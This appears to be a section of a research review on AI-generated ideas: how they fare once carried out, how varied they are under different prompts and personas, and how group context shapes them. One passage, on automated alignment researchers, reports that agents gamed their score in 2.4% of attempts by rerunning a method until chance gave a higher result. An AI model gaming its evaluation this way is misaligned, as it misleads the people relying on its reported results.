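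Buyers know what they want but not whether a company could make it. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers, so the judges knew the background well. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Experts like these can spot a suggestion that won't work, but they may also underrate an unfamiliar one that would. Models that rated the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists, which is another reason to distrust a loop that stops when a model gives an idea full marks.

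### Ratings before and after the work

The most direct way to test ideas is to carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them an idea for a study of language models, without saying where it came from. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Experts then reviewed the results blind, and their scores could be compared with those other reviewers had given the ideas alone.

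| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored higher on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The evidence is solid that the AI ideas' scores fell much further. Scores before and after were only weakly related, so reviewers were not good at predicting which ideas would turn out well.

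Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high costs. The AI ideas also suited the available resources less well, even though both the people and the model had been told to propose something feasible within three months. One AI proposal was praised for planning to have native speakers judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way and from none of the human ideas, but leaving those six out does not change the result.

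The way the agent picked its ideas may have widened the gap. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Selecting so heavily for ideas that look good on paper will tend to favour ideas with faults that a written description doesn't reveal.

Newer models do much better when they can see results and try again. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. When the task was to train a small model to solve maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the best student in a Stanford course (68.8%). When the task was to train a small language model quickly, Claude Opus 4.5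 cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. In a test with GPT-5, ideas guided by earlier results did better than the same number of ideas generated without them.

By August 2026, models were outperforming experienced people on some problems of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of faults such as deception and flattery. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise after every result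 and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results. Even so, giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Like GPT-4 in the cafeteria task, these agents worked towards a score, but theirs came from tests of the trained models. For every fault, the top-scoring method also improved results on a separate test that the agents never saw and that didn't count towards their score. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in case chance produced a higher score. Success on a measurable task also doesn't show that an idea is novel. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reported that research by 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories was rigorous but less novel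 than people's.

A group planning a library open day can't run 150 versions of it and keep the best. The closest it can get to a test is to ask its own members, who know about the budget, the volunteers and the director, and an agent working without people doesn't get their feedback.

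## Can prompts make a model's ideas more varied?

In the product study by Terwiesch and colleagues, buyers liked GPT-4's ideas better than the students' ideas, but GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. The researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, on business problems, the consequences of imagined events and uses for everyday objects. In each one, the ideas produced by a model or with its help were less diverse. Uniform writing explains little of the gap between the two sets of product ideas, since 80 to 90% of it remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas in the same style.

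Prompts can close much of this gap, and in some experiments all of it. But most of the gain comes from running many separate sessions with different prompts, whereas a group usually has one agent in one conversation.

### Why separate sessions produce similar ideas

If a hundred libraries each open a fresh chat and ask the same model for one open-day activity, many will probably get the same answer, perhaps a treasure hunt. A hundred librarians would come up with a wider range. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, explain this difference by how knowledge is divided among people, each of whom knows a small and unusual part of it. A birdwatcher inventing a fitness product might suggest an app that plans hikes around seasonal migration. A language model learns from text by millions of such people, but training merges that text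 into one set of probabilities, which every new session draws on.

Later training narrows the range further. Once a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and the raters still tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. Where several answers are equally good, this preference changes their probabilities as follows:

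$$p_{\text{after}} \propto (p_{\text{before}})^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and $\beta$ measures how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, $\gamma$ is above 1, and answers that were already likely become more likely. Suppose the model originally proposed a treasure hunt 50% of the time, a talk by a local author 30% of the time and a bookbinding workshop 20% of the time. With a $\gamma$ of 4, the shares become 87%, 11% and 2%, even though nobody thinks the treasure hunt is the better idea. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a collapse on this scale, with models giving the same option in more than 94% of calls when they should have chosen evenly among several.

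A model's ideas also become less varied as a session goes on, because its earlier ideas become part of the context for later ones. If its first idea for a fitness product is a device that tracks progress, its later ideas tend to combine sensors and feedback too. This effect is called fixation, and psychologists have long observed it in people.

### Thirty-five prompts for GPT-4

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compared 35 prompts that all asked GPT-4 for new products for college students that would sell for under $50. For most prompts, they collected 1,000 ideas in ten sessions of 100.

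They turned each idea into a list of numbers and measured variety by cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists point:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers. Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A heated coffee mug and a desk lamp for studying scored 0.36, while two clothing repair kits scored 0.82. The researchers counted two ideas as identical if they scored about 0.8 or higher. A pool of ideas is more diverse when its average similarity is lower.

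| Source of the ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.243 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.255 |
| "You are an extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| "You are Steve Jobs" | 0.368 |
| Promise of a $200 tip for novel ideas | 0.374 |
| Basic request | 0.377 |
| "You are the most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| Creative entrepreneur, with a demand for "diverse and bold" ideas | 0.393 |
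| Successful ideas as examples | 0.403 |
| Examples, with figures for how similar they are | 0.432 |

Most changes in wording made little difference. The Steve Jobs prompt produced only slightly more varied ideas than the one about the most boring person alive. The creative entrepreneur prompt produced more similar ideas when it insisted that they be diverse. Including examples of good ideas also made the output more uniform, as one would expect from fixation. This matters for an agent taking part in a group, because the group's conversation fills its context with examples.

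Only the step-by-step prompt produced ideas nearly as varied as the students'. It told the model to list 100 short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions. The original GPT-4 couldn't handle the prompt at that length, so Meincke and colleagues ran it on a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Changing the model may account for much of the improvement. When Terwiesch and colleagues later gave a version of GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary prompt, its ideas had an average similarity of just 0.244. On GPT-4o, a step-by-step prompt lowered similarity only from 0.321 to 0.302.

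Meincke and colleagues also estimated how many different ideas a prompt could ever yield, this time with GPT-4 Turbo for both prompts. The method resembles one that ecologists use to count the fish in a pond: the more often a net brings up fish that someone has already marked, the smaller the pond must be. In the simplest version, a prompt can produce $T$ different ideas, all equally likely, and $N$ attempts then yield about

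$$U = T\,(1 - e^{-N/T})$$

different ones. With the step-by-step prompt, 11.7% of about 1,200 ideas were repeats, which leaves $U \approx 1{,}060$ and makes $T$ about 4,700. With the basic prompt, 13.8% were repeats, and the estimate was about 3,700.

These totals are rough because some ideas were more likely than others. In one sample of about 1,200, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of step-by-step runs in which the model skipped the revision. The prompt's advantage was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and disappeared after about 750. A group that wants twenty ideas won't come close to these limits.

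### Counting kinds of ideas

Cosine similarity partly measures wording. Deng and colleagues give the example of two ideas from people that both amount to eating more fruit but score only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a model, score 0.71. The researchers therefore gave every fitness idea three labels: the area of fitness it serves (nine categories), the psychological need it meets (nine) and the form the product takes (ten). They then used three measures of diversity:

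- **Categories covered:** how many of the 28 categories appear anywhere in the pool.
- **Combinations covered:** how many different sets of three labels appear, out of a possible 9 × 9 × 10 = 810.
- **Average distance:** the number of labels on which two ideas differ, from 0 to 3, averaged over all pairs.

Their own example uses two ideas with these labels:

| | Area of fitness | Psychological need | Product form |
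|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | Cardio and endurance | Progress and mastery | Subscription or coaching |
| Idea 2 | Strength and muscle | Progress and mastery | Smart equipment |

The pair covers five categories (two areas, one need and two forms) and two combinations. The ideas differ in area and form but share a need, so the distance between them is 2. If a third idea had the same labels as idea 1, the counts would stay the same, but the average distance between pairs would fall to (2 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.33.

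Broad categories miss some differences between ideas. The kettlebell and the jump rope might differ in only one label, and two quite different smart weights might have all the same labels. Another limitation is that a model, GPT-4o, did the labelling, but a second model agreed with 77% of its labels, and the main results were the same with either.

### Personas spread out the starting points

In Deng and colleagues' first experiment, 99 people each thought up ten fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions, with its earlier ideas in the context. The researchers ran two more sets of 99 sessions with persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a described person. For one set, they used well-known figures in the fitness business, such as a co-founder of Peloton. For the other, they drew personas at random from a public collection of 200,000, including a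 dairy farmer, a quantum physicist and an old lady who loves gossiping about politicians.

| | Categories covered | Combinations covered | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.3 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 8.7 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 27 | 164 | 12.3 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 14.1 | 0.875 |

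The researchers drew ten participants or sessions at random and looked only at their first ideas, to see where sessions start before fixation can set in. The last column measures fixation as the slope of a straight line through the running total of categories in each session, and a lower slope means more fixation. Each idea has three labels, so the highest possible slope is 3.

Without personas, GPT-4o's 990 ideas covered fewer than half as many combinations as people's ideas did. Ordinary personas eliminated this gap by making the first idea in each session more varied. With personas, the first ideas from ten sessions covered about 14 categories instead of 9, almost the same number as the first ideas from ten people.

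Within each session, ordinary personas made fixation worse. The slope fell from 1.023 to 0.875, or from about nine new categories to about eight over the nine ideas after the first. The persona stays in the context throughout, so a model prompted as a dairy farmer is still giving a dairy farmer's ideas by the tenth. The pool as a whole gained variety because 99 sessions can cover far more between them if they cover different areas, even when each area is slightly smaller.

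The creative personas did less well, probably because nearly all of them come from one industry and so share many of the same associations. How creative they are probably has little to do with it. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how different sets of personas affected GPT-4o's product ideas. Personas of near-identical business students produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.309, barely below the 0.321 without personas. Students with very different lives brought it down to 0.250. A set of stranger characters, including a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud, did no better, at 0.276, because its ideas moved away from people's but still clustered together.

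Personas don't always make ideas more varied, though. In one of the older datasets that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4 suggested ways for businesses to reuse materials and cut waste. Random personas raised the similarity of its solutions from 0.562 to 0.620. The effect may depend on the task, the personas or the model.

### Listing ideas before writing them out

Since personas increase fixation, Deng and colleagues' second experiment combined them with a step-by-step prompt. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then turned each into a one-sentence idea. Because the titles are short, early ideas have less text to influence later ones, and the model is then instructed to move away from any pattern that has formed. People did an equivalent task, writing ten short summaries on one page and then revising them to be more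 distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so every condition in the comparison has 83 participants or sessions.

| | Combinations, ordinary | Combinations, step-by-step | Slope, ordinary | Slope, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.020 | 1.035 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 | 1.023 | 1.354 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.875 | 1.067 |

Given both ordinary personas and the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o covered 240 combinations, 22% more than people working in the usual way. The step-by-step procedure did not make people's ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues compare this with the finding that trying not to think of a white bear brings it to mind. A simpler explanation is that people made less effort, because revising ten ideas is tedious and the instructions let them add detail to an idea that already seemed unique instead of changing it.

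The comparison for the model isn't entirely fair either, because it wrote ideas one at a time in the ordinary conditions but all ten at once with the step-by-step prompt. Deng and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o revise the ideas it had already written one at a time. The number of combinations rose much less, from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them. Most of the benefit seems to come from planning the whole list in short form before writing any idea in full. An agent that posts one finished idea at a time in a chat would miss most of that benefit, unless the program has the model draft a list privately and posts only some of the results.

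### Newer models start closer together

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments with two newer models. Without personas, GPT-5.6 Sol, run in August 2026, produced more similar ideas across sessions than GPT-4o did. The first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Ten ideas with identical labels would cover three categories, so the ten sessions began with nearly the same kind of product.

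| Combinations covered | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, step-by-step | 264 | 263 | 274 |

The newer models gained at least as much from the prompts as GPT-4o did. All three ended up well above people's 208 combinations, even though the newer two started with less varied ideas. (The GPT-4o figure is 264 here, not 240, because this comparison uses all 99 sessions.) Choosing ordinary personas over creative ones also mattered less for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first ideas were about equally varied with either kind.

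Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability and obedience to instructions pushes newer models towards the same starting points. Terwiesch and colleagues were more hopeful, because most of the models they tested, released up to February 2025, gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. But they drew those ideas from sessions that produced a hundred each, so a model could use its earlier ideas to avoid repeating itself. Looking only at first ideas removes that help. The least varied model in their tests was also one of the newest, o3-mini, which kept returning to desk organisers. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change its result.

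### Randomness, probabilities and other techniques

Developers can make a model's ideas slightly more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of text is. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced the similarity of GPT-4o's product ideas from 0.382 to 0.321. In the fitness task, raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations from 89 to 97, but at 2 the output was often gibberish. GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting.

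Raising the temperature has little effect because a model can favour one option so heavily. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that the gap between a model's favourite option and the alternatives could exceed 14 units on a logarithmic scale. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the odds in favour of that option $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature halves the exponent, which still leaves odds of $e^{7}$, or about 1,100 to one.

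Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for a set with probabilities, it should give a typical set, which has to contain different jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which produces more unusual ones. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from direct requests, and more capable models benefited more.

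The probabilities themselves may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers at once worked about as well, and sometimes better. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing the languages a model reasons in raises the limit on how varied its answers can become.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on the college-product task:

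| Method, with GPT-4o unless stated | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.227 |
| Ideas pooled from four companies' models | 0.237 |
| Random student personas | 0.243 |
| A student names the problem, GPT-4o finds a new solution | 0.261 |
| Random design constraints | 0.265 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.302 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.314 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.321 |
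| "Make this idea bolder", twice | 0.425 |
| One idea per session | 0.548 |

The most effective methods changed the problem the model worked on or the point of view it took. A constraint such as "must fold flat to fit in an envelope" rules out the easy answers, which an unrelated sonnet does not do. Pooling ideas from four companies' models produced almost as much variety as the students did, but the best single model in the pool was nearly as varied, at 0.244. The main advantage of pooling is that nobody has to find out beforehand which model is the most varied.

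Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas made the pool much less diverse. The model revised each idea separately, and many of the revised ideas included a scent. The step-by-step prompt also asks for boldness, but it increases diversity, probably because it has the model compare the ideas with one another. Luan and colleagues' method, which revises an idea until another agent gives it full marks, could also reduce diversity because each revision concerns a single idea.

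Asking for one idea per session gave the worst result. Psychologists recommend that people work separately and pool their ideas, but copies of a model have the same knowledge, and nothing stops them from repeating one another if they can't see earlier ideas. Seeing earlier ideas makes a model's later ones more similar to them, but also lets it avoid outright repetition.

Generating more ideas also helps. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea (1 minus the similarity) fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at that point. This could help a company that can sift through a thousand ideas, but it wouldn't help three people in a chat.

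### More varied ideas, but not better ones

Personas can make a pool of ideas more varied without making the individual ideas more creative. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that personas left rated creativity unchanged, since judges rate each idea on its own. A model without personas keeps giving the most typical answer overall, while a model with them gives an answer typical of a dairy farmer, then one typical of a physicist. These answers can differ widely without any of them being especially original. Hu and colleagues' teams also submitted only one idea at a time, so any variety their agents had at the start could raise the ratings only if it led the team to pick a better idea.

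None of this section's prompting experiments on product ideas had judges or buyers rate the more varied pools. Terwiesch and colleagues' original comparison gives some reason for caution about their value. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to buy the product, and it was no more novel on average. Some of the kinds of ideas that GPT-4 missed were evidently not worth much. Despite its narrower range, GPT-4 also matched the students in the number of ideas that scored above the middle of the combined pool on both appeal and novelty, with 48 out of 200 each.

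Variety is still useful because it makes a single obstacle less likely to rule out every idea, as with the brick ideas that needed an oven. Ten versions of a treasure hunt would all fail if the library had no volunteers to spare.

### One agent in one conversation

The largest gains in variety in these experiments came from using dozens of separate sessions, but a group normally has one agent with one set of instructions and one growing history. The group wouldn't notice if forty others received the same first suggestion. That repetition is a problem for a company that runs forty groups, or for a market in which every firm asks the same model.

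The group would notice fixation, and a persona makes it worse. An ordinary persona lowered the number of new categories per idea from 0.99 to 0.82 on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.90 to 0.68 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the library's agent is told to be a retired fireworks expert, its first idea might be one that none of the planners would have had, but by the fifth its ideas may have become repetitive. For one agent in one chat, the step-by-step prompt is better because it reduces fixation within a session.

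The people in the chat may provide some of the variety that a persona would. Their messages differ from group to group, which should send the agent in different directions. The experiment in which students named the problem and GPT-4o looked for another solution suggests this can happen. But its variety came from a hundred student ideas, and three colleagues discussing a single open day will supply far fewer starting points. Their suggestions also act as examples, and giving GPT-4 examples made its ideas more alike.

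A developer can also run several model sessions behind one visible agent. Each time the agent is due to speak, the program could call the model ten times in separate contexts, with a different persona each time, and post the two or three ideas that differ most from those the group already has. This would give the group the benefit of separate starting points without making people read every idea. The experiments with personas and step-by-step prompts measured pools of ideas that no group discussed, so they don't show whether people would choose any of the more varied ideas.

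## Can prompts make a model's ideas fit the group's own situation?

A persona prompt may get the library's agent to suggest something none of the planners would have thought of. But the prompt doesn't include the director's refusal to give away library property, so the suggestion may be impossible to carry out.

An agent can lack three kinds of context. The first is facts that someone could write down, such as the budget or the director's refusal, and a prompt can supply these once somebody does. The second is decisions that the group made aloud during the session, such as opening at ten and dropping the book sale. A prompt can supply these only if a person or a program keeps updating it while the group talks. The third is experience that nobody has put into words. For example, one planner who has run four open days feels that families won't climb to the second floor, but she would struggle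 to justify it. A prompt can't supply this kind of experience until someone has found words for it.

### One team, three requests

In this invented example, a team of nine wants to improve its hybrid meetings, in which some people sit in a room and others join by video. (The Koala groups discussed the same topic, but only in general terms.) The team asks a model the same question three times. First it sends only the question. The second time it adds a half-page brief that someone wrote on Monday. The third time it replaces the brief with a live transcript of the team's discussion.

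| What the model can know | Bare question | Written brief | Live transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common complaints about hybrid meetings, and the usual remedies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four of the nine work remotely, and there is no money until April | No | Yes | Only if someone mentions it |
| The team tried joining from separate laptops last year and gave up because of the echo | No | Yes | Only if someone mentions it |
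| Ten minutes ago, the team ruled out moving the meeting to the afternoon | No | No | Yes |
| Ana's "fine, maybe" meant no | No | No | The words, but not the tone |
| The remote members go quiet because the manager sums up too early | No | No | Only if someone dares to say it |

Given only the question, the model can suggest only what suits most teams, and separate laptops may well be near the top of its list. The brief rules those out, but it is days old, so the model may propose an afternoon meeting just after the team has rejected one. The spending freeze may never come up in the transcript, because people seldom say aloud what everyone in the room already knows. A developer can supply both the brief and the transcript, which covers everything except the last two rows, but the last row may be the main problem.

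### What people think of telling a model

People vary a great deal in what they choose to tell a model. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) observed 18 pairs of software professionals designing a phone app that helps students find bicycle parking on or near a campus. Each pair had up to 90 minutes and a requirements document with the app's goal, six features and pictures of the screens. The sessions took place over Zoom between autumn 2023 and early 2024, and participants could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model was a tool rather than a participant agent, because each chat window served one person and the model had only what that person typed.

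Two pairs did not use the model. Five used it much like a search engine and usually gave it none of the requirements. Eight had it generate parts of the design, and four of these pasted in the whole document. Of the other four, one gave it the goal and the six features, one gave it a paraphrase, one gave it the goal alone, and one gave it only a comparison with a car park. The last three pairs had the model produce the entire design. All three gave it the six features, and one also gave it the whole document.

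Only four pairs told the model about constraints or decisions from outside the chat. One pair told it that the app should work on any device and later that they were "going to use React", a set of tools for building apps. The pairs talked throughout their sessions, so they must have settled many such points. Passing on a decision takes more thought than pasting in a document, because someone has to notice that the model doesn't have it.

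Jackson, Liebel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design*, searched the same pairs' finished designs for creative elements, meaning parts that were new, surprising and valuable compared with the requirements document. They found 29 elements across 13 of the 18 designs and traced each to its source. Together, the two papers show how these elements relate to what each pair told the model. An element is "joint" if the model developed a person's idea or if someone got a new idea from the model's answer.

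| What the pair told the model | Pairs | Pairs with creative elements | Elements from people | Joint elements | Elements from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (did without it) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Short questions, usually without requirements | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the goal, or only an analogy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| The goal and features, or a paraphrase | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
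| The whole document, for parts of the design | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The features or more, for the entire design | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the model's own contributions went to the two pairs that had told it very little about the task. One of them just asked for help designing an app "that finds me a secure bike park", and got four creative elements from the answers. Jackson and colleagues suspect that copying in the requirements limited the model's contributions by fixing the problem in advance, so that it returned a design that matched the document and went no further.

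That may be so, but the measure favours sparse prompts because it counted an element as new only if the document didn't contain or imply it. A model that hasn't seen the document will produce such elements without being especially inventive. The pair with the open request also had to delete features that nobody had asked for. Ideas further from the brief may not help a group that wants ideas to fit its situation.

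One of the four pairs that pasted in the whole document still got new ideas from the model, which directly supplied two of the pair's four creative elements. That pair had asked for requirements that applied to the whole app, and the model proposed accessibility and data protection. This suggests that a group may be able to give a model all its facts and still get something new, as long as it asks for what the brief leaves out. Four pairs are too few to be sure.

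A detailed prompt may also produce a first answer good enough that people stop looking for others. Only three pairs asked the model for an alternative, and Jackson and colleagues think detailed prompts may explain why some of the other pairs settled early on the first appealing design they saw.

### Does a fuller brief improve the ideas?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, surveyed 65 software practitioners, who named dependence on project context as one of the limitations of using models for design. Yet few experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary what a model can read about a group and measure how well its ideas suit that group. The closest experiments use public documents or study people working without human teammates.

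In the largest study, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten models generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 topics in machine learning. The models received either the topic alone or the topic with the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers. In the main comparison, with four models from 2025, the papers made little difference to average quality or novelty but had more effect on diversity. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less diverse than ideas based on the topic alone. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, diversity rose by 10.2 to 18.1% for four of the five ways of choosing the papers.

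A group normally gives its agent one brief, so it should expect the narrowing. A brief is supposed to rule things out, so this isn't necessarily a loss. The planners are better off if the ideas that disappear are ones the library can't afford.

It would be a loss if the model paid attention to only part of the brief. To find out which papers an idea depended on, the researchers removed one paper at a time and checked how the model's probabilities for the same text changed:

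$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{JS}\left(\pi_j,\ \pi_j^{-k}\right)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the set of probabilities for the $j$-th fragment of text when the model has all eight papers, and $\pi_j^{-k}$ is the same set without paper $k$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Averaging over the $n$ fragments gives a high score to a paper that strongly influenced the text. The researchers calculated this score separately for an idea's motivation, core, approach and plan for testing. In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the highest scores across all four parts. Even after shuffling, the first paper in the list received between 21.7 and 34.5% of the total influence, when an equal share would be 12.5%. If briefs for groups work the same way, a brief that opens with the card catalogue could produce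 many ideas about cards.

Newer models seem to benefit slightly more from being given papers. From the 2025 models to their 2026 successors, the average quality of ideas fell by 0.34 points on a ten-point scale without papers, but by only 0.09 with them. The pattern differed between model families, and the quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with those of three doctoral students. The scores covered validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, but not whether an idea suited a particular laboratory's equipment and staff.

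The way a developer arranges the documents may improve the model's ideas a little. In *Graph2Idea* (2026), a model's ideas were modestly higher in novelty, quality and feasibility when it received the content of research papers as a network of linked concepts rather than as ordinary text.

Directing a model to the relevant part of a document may do more. In *DocuTeam*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to improve half-finished plans for an academic workshop and a sports day, each with its own constraints. Everyone worked with a team of AI agents, running on GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, in two versions of the system. In one version, people opened a chat about the whole document. In the other, they could attach a discussion to one part of it, and the agents also started discussions when the text changed. Two experienced event organisers rated the plans without knowing which version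 had produced them.

| Average rating (1–5) | Chat about the whole document | Discussions attached to parts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 2.28 | 3.25 |
| Relevance | 2.78 | 3.30 |
| Novelty | 2.68 | 3.20 |
| Workability | 3.28 | 3.40 |

The gain in specificity was the largest and most certain of the four, and extra facts don't explain it, because the agents could read the document in both versions. One participant said that in the ordinary chat they had to keep explaining what they wanted. But the better version differed from the ordinary chat in several ways at once, and also made it easier to move an agent's suggestion into the plan. People using it changed about 40% more words, and longer plans can easily look more specific. Workability hardly changed, which the organisers attributed to lack of time, since few plans under either version were complete enough to use.

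### Keeping up with the group's decisions

A model given a transcript to keep it informed of the group's decisions can still miss what the conversation implies. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 137 meetings in which four people with assigned roles designed a remote control. GPT-4o stood in for one of them, using a profile of the person, a briefing on points they might raise, and the latest 50 turns of the conversation. In 26% of cases, it came up with the ideas that the real person went on to contribute, and in 51% it stayed silent.

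Another version received only the latest 20 turns but kept a running record of the meeting: the current topic, decisions, open questions, each person's stance, the points already covered and whose turn it was. It came up with the absent person's idea in 52% of cases. In one meeting, somebody asked whether the lights would go beneath the buttons. The record showed an open question, a point about lights in the briefing that nobody had raised yet, and a good match with the absent person's role. The model had stayed silent here when it had only the transcript, but with the record it suggested putting the lights around or inside the buttons, which is what the real participant said next.

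The version with the record had other additions too, including a step that corrected the record after each turn. In a test on 20 meetings, replacing both the record and the correction step with 50 turns of transcript lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points. Removing only the correction step lowered it by about 4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the record. When the model had the record, lengthening the transcript from 10 turns to 30 made little difference.

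This is good evidence about how well the model follows a meeting, but weaker evidence about how good its ideas are. The model got credit only for matching what one person actually said, so a better suggestion would have counted as a miss. Because the meetings were recordings, the participants also couldn't react to its suggestions. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may be better at picking decisions out of a raw transcript.

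A short record also leaves things out. One prompt in *Towards AI as Colleagues* tells the model to summarize the team's conversation in no more than three sentences, ideally under 15 words. A summary that short can record that the library planners dropped the book sale, but probably not why, and the reason might rule out many other ideas. Another prompt in the same system has the model copy the person's messages exactly and condense only what the AI team members wrote. This seems better for a group, since people's own words contain their decisions. Some systems combine the conversation with written facts. The assistant in *InsightToast* (2026) follows a live meeting and fetches relevant information from a collection of documents about it.

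A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap suggests that a model produces worse plans when it has only a conversation to work from. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 194 pairs of employees 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. To prevent vague answers, every item had to name something specific or include a figure. Half the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot as they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan in a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Their plans averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs that could use Copilot freely. Farach and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that Copilot had no access to what the pair knew about the organisation.

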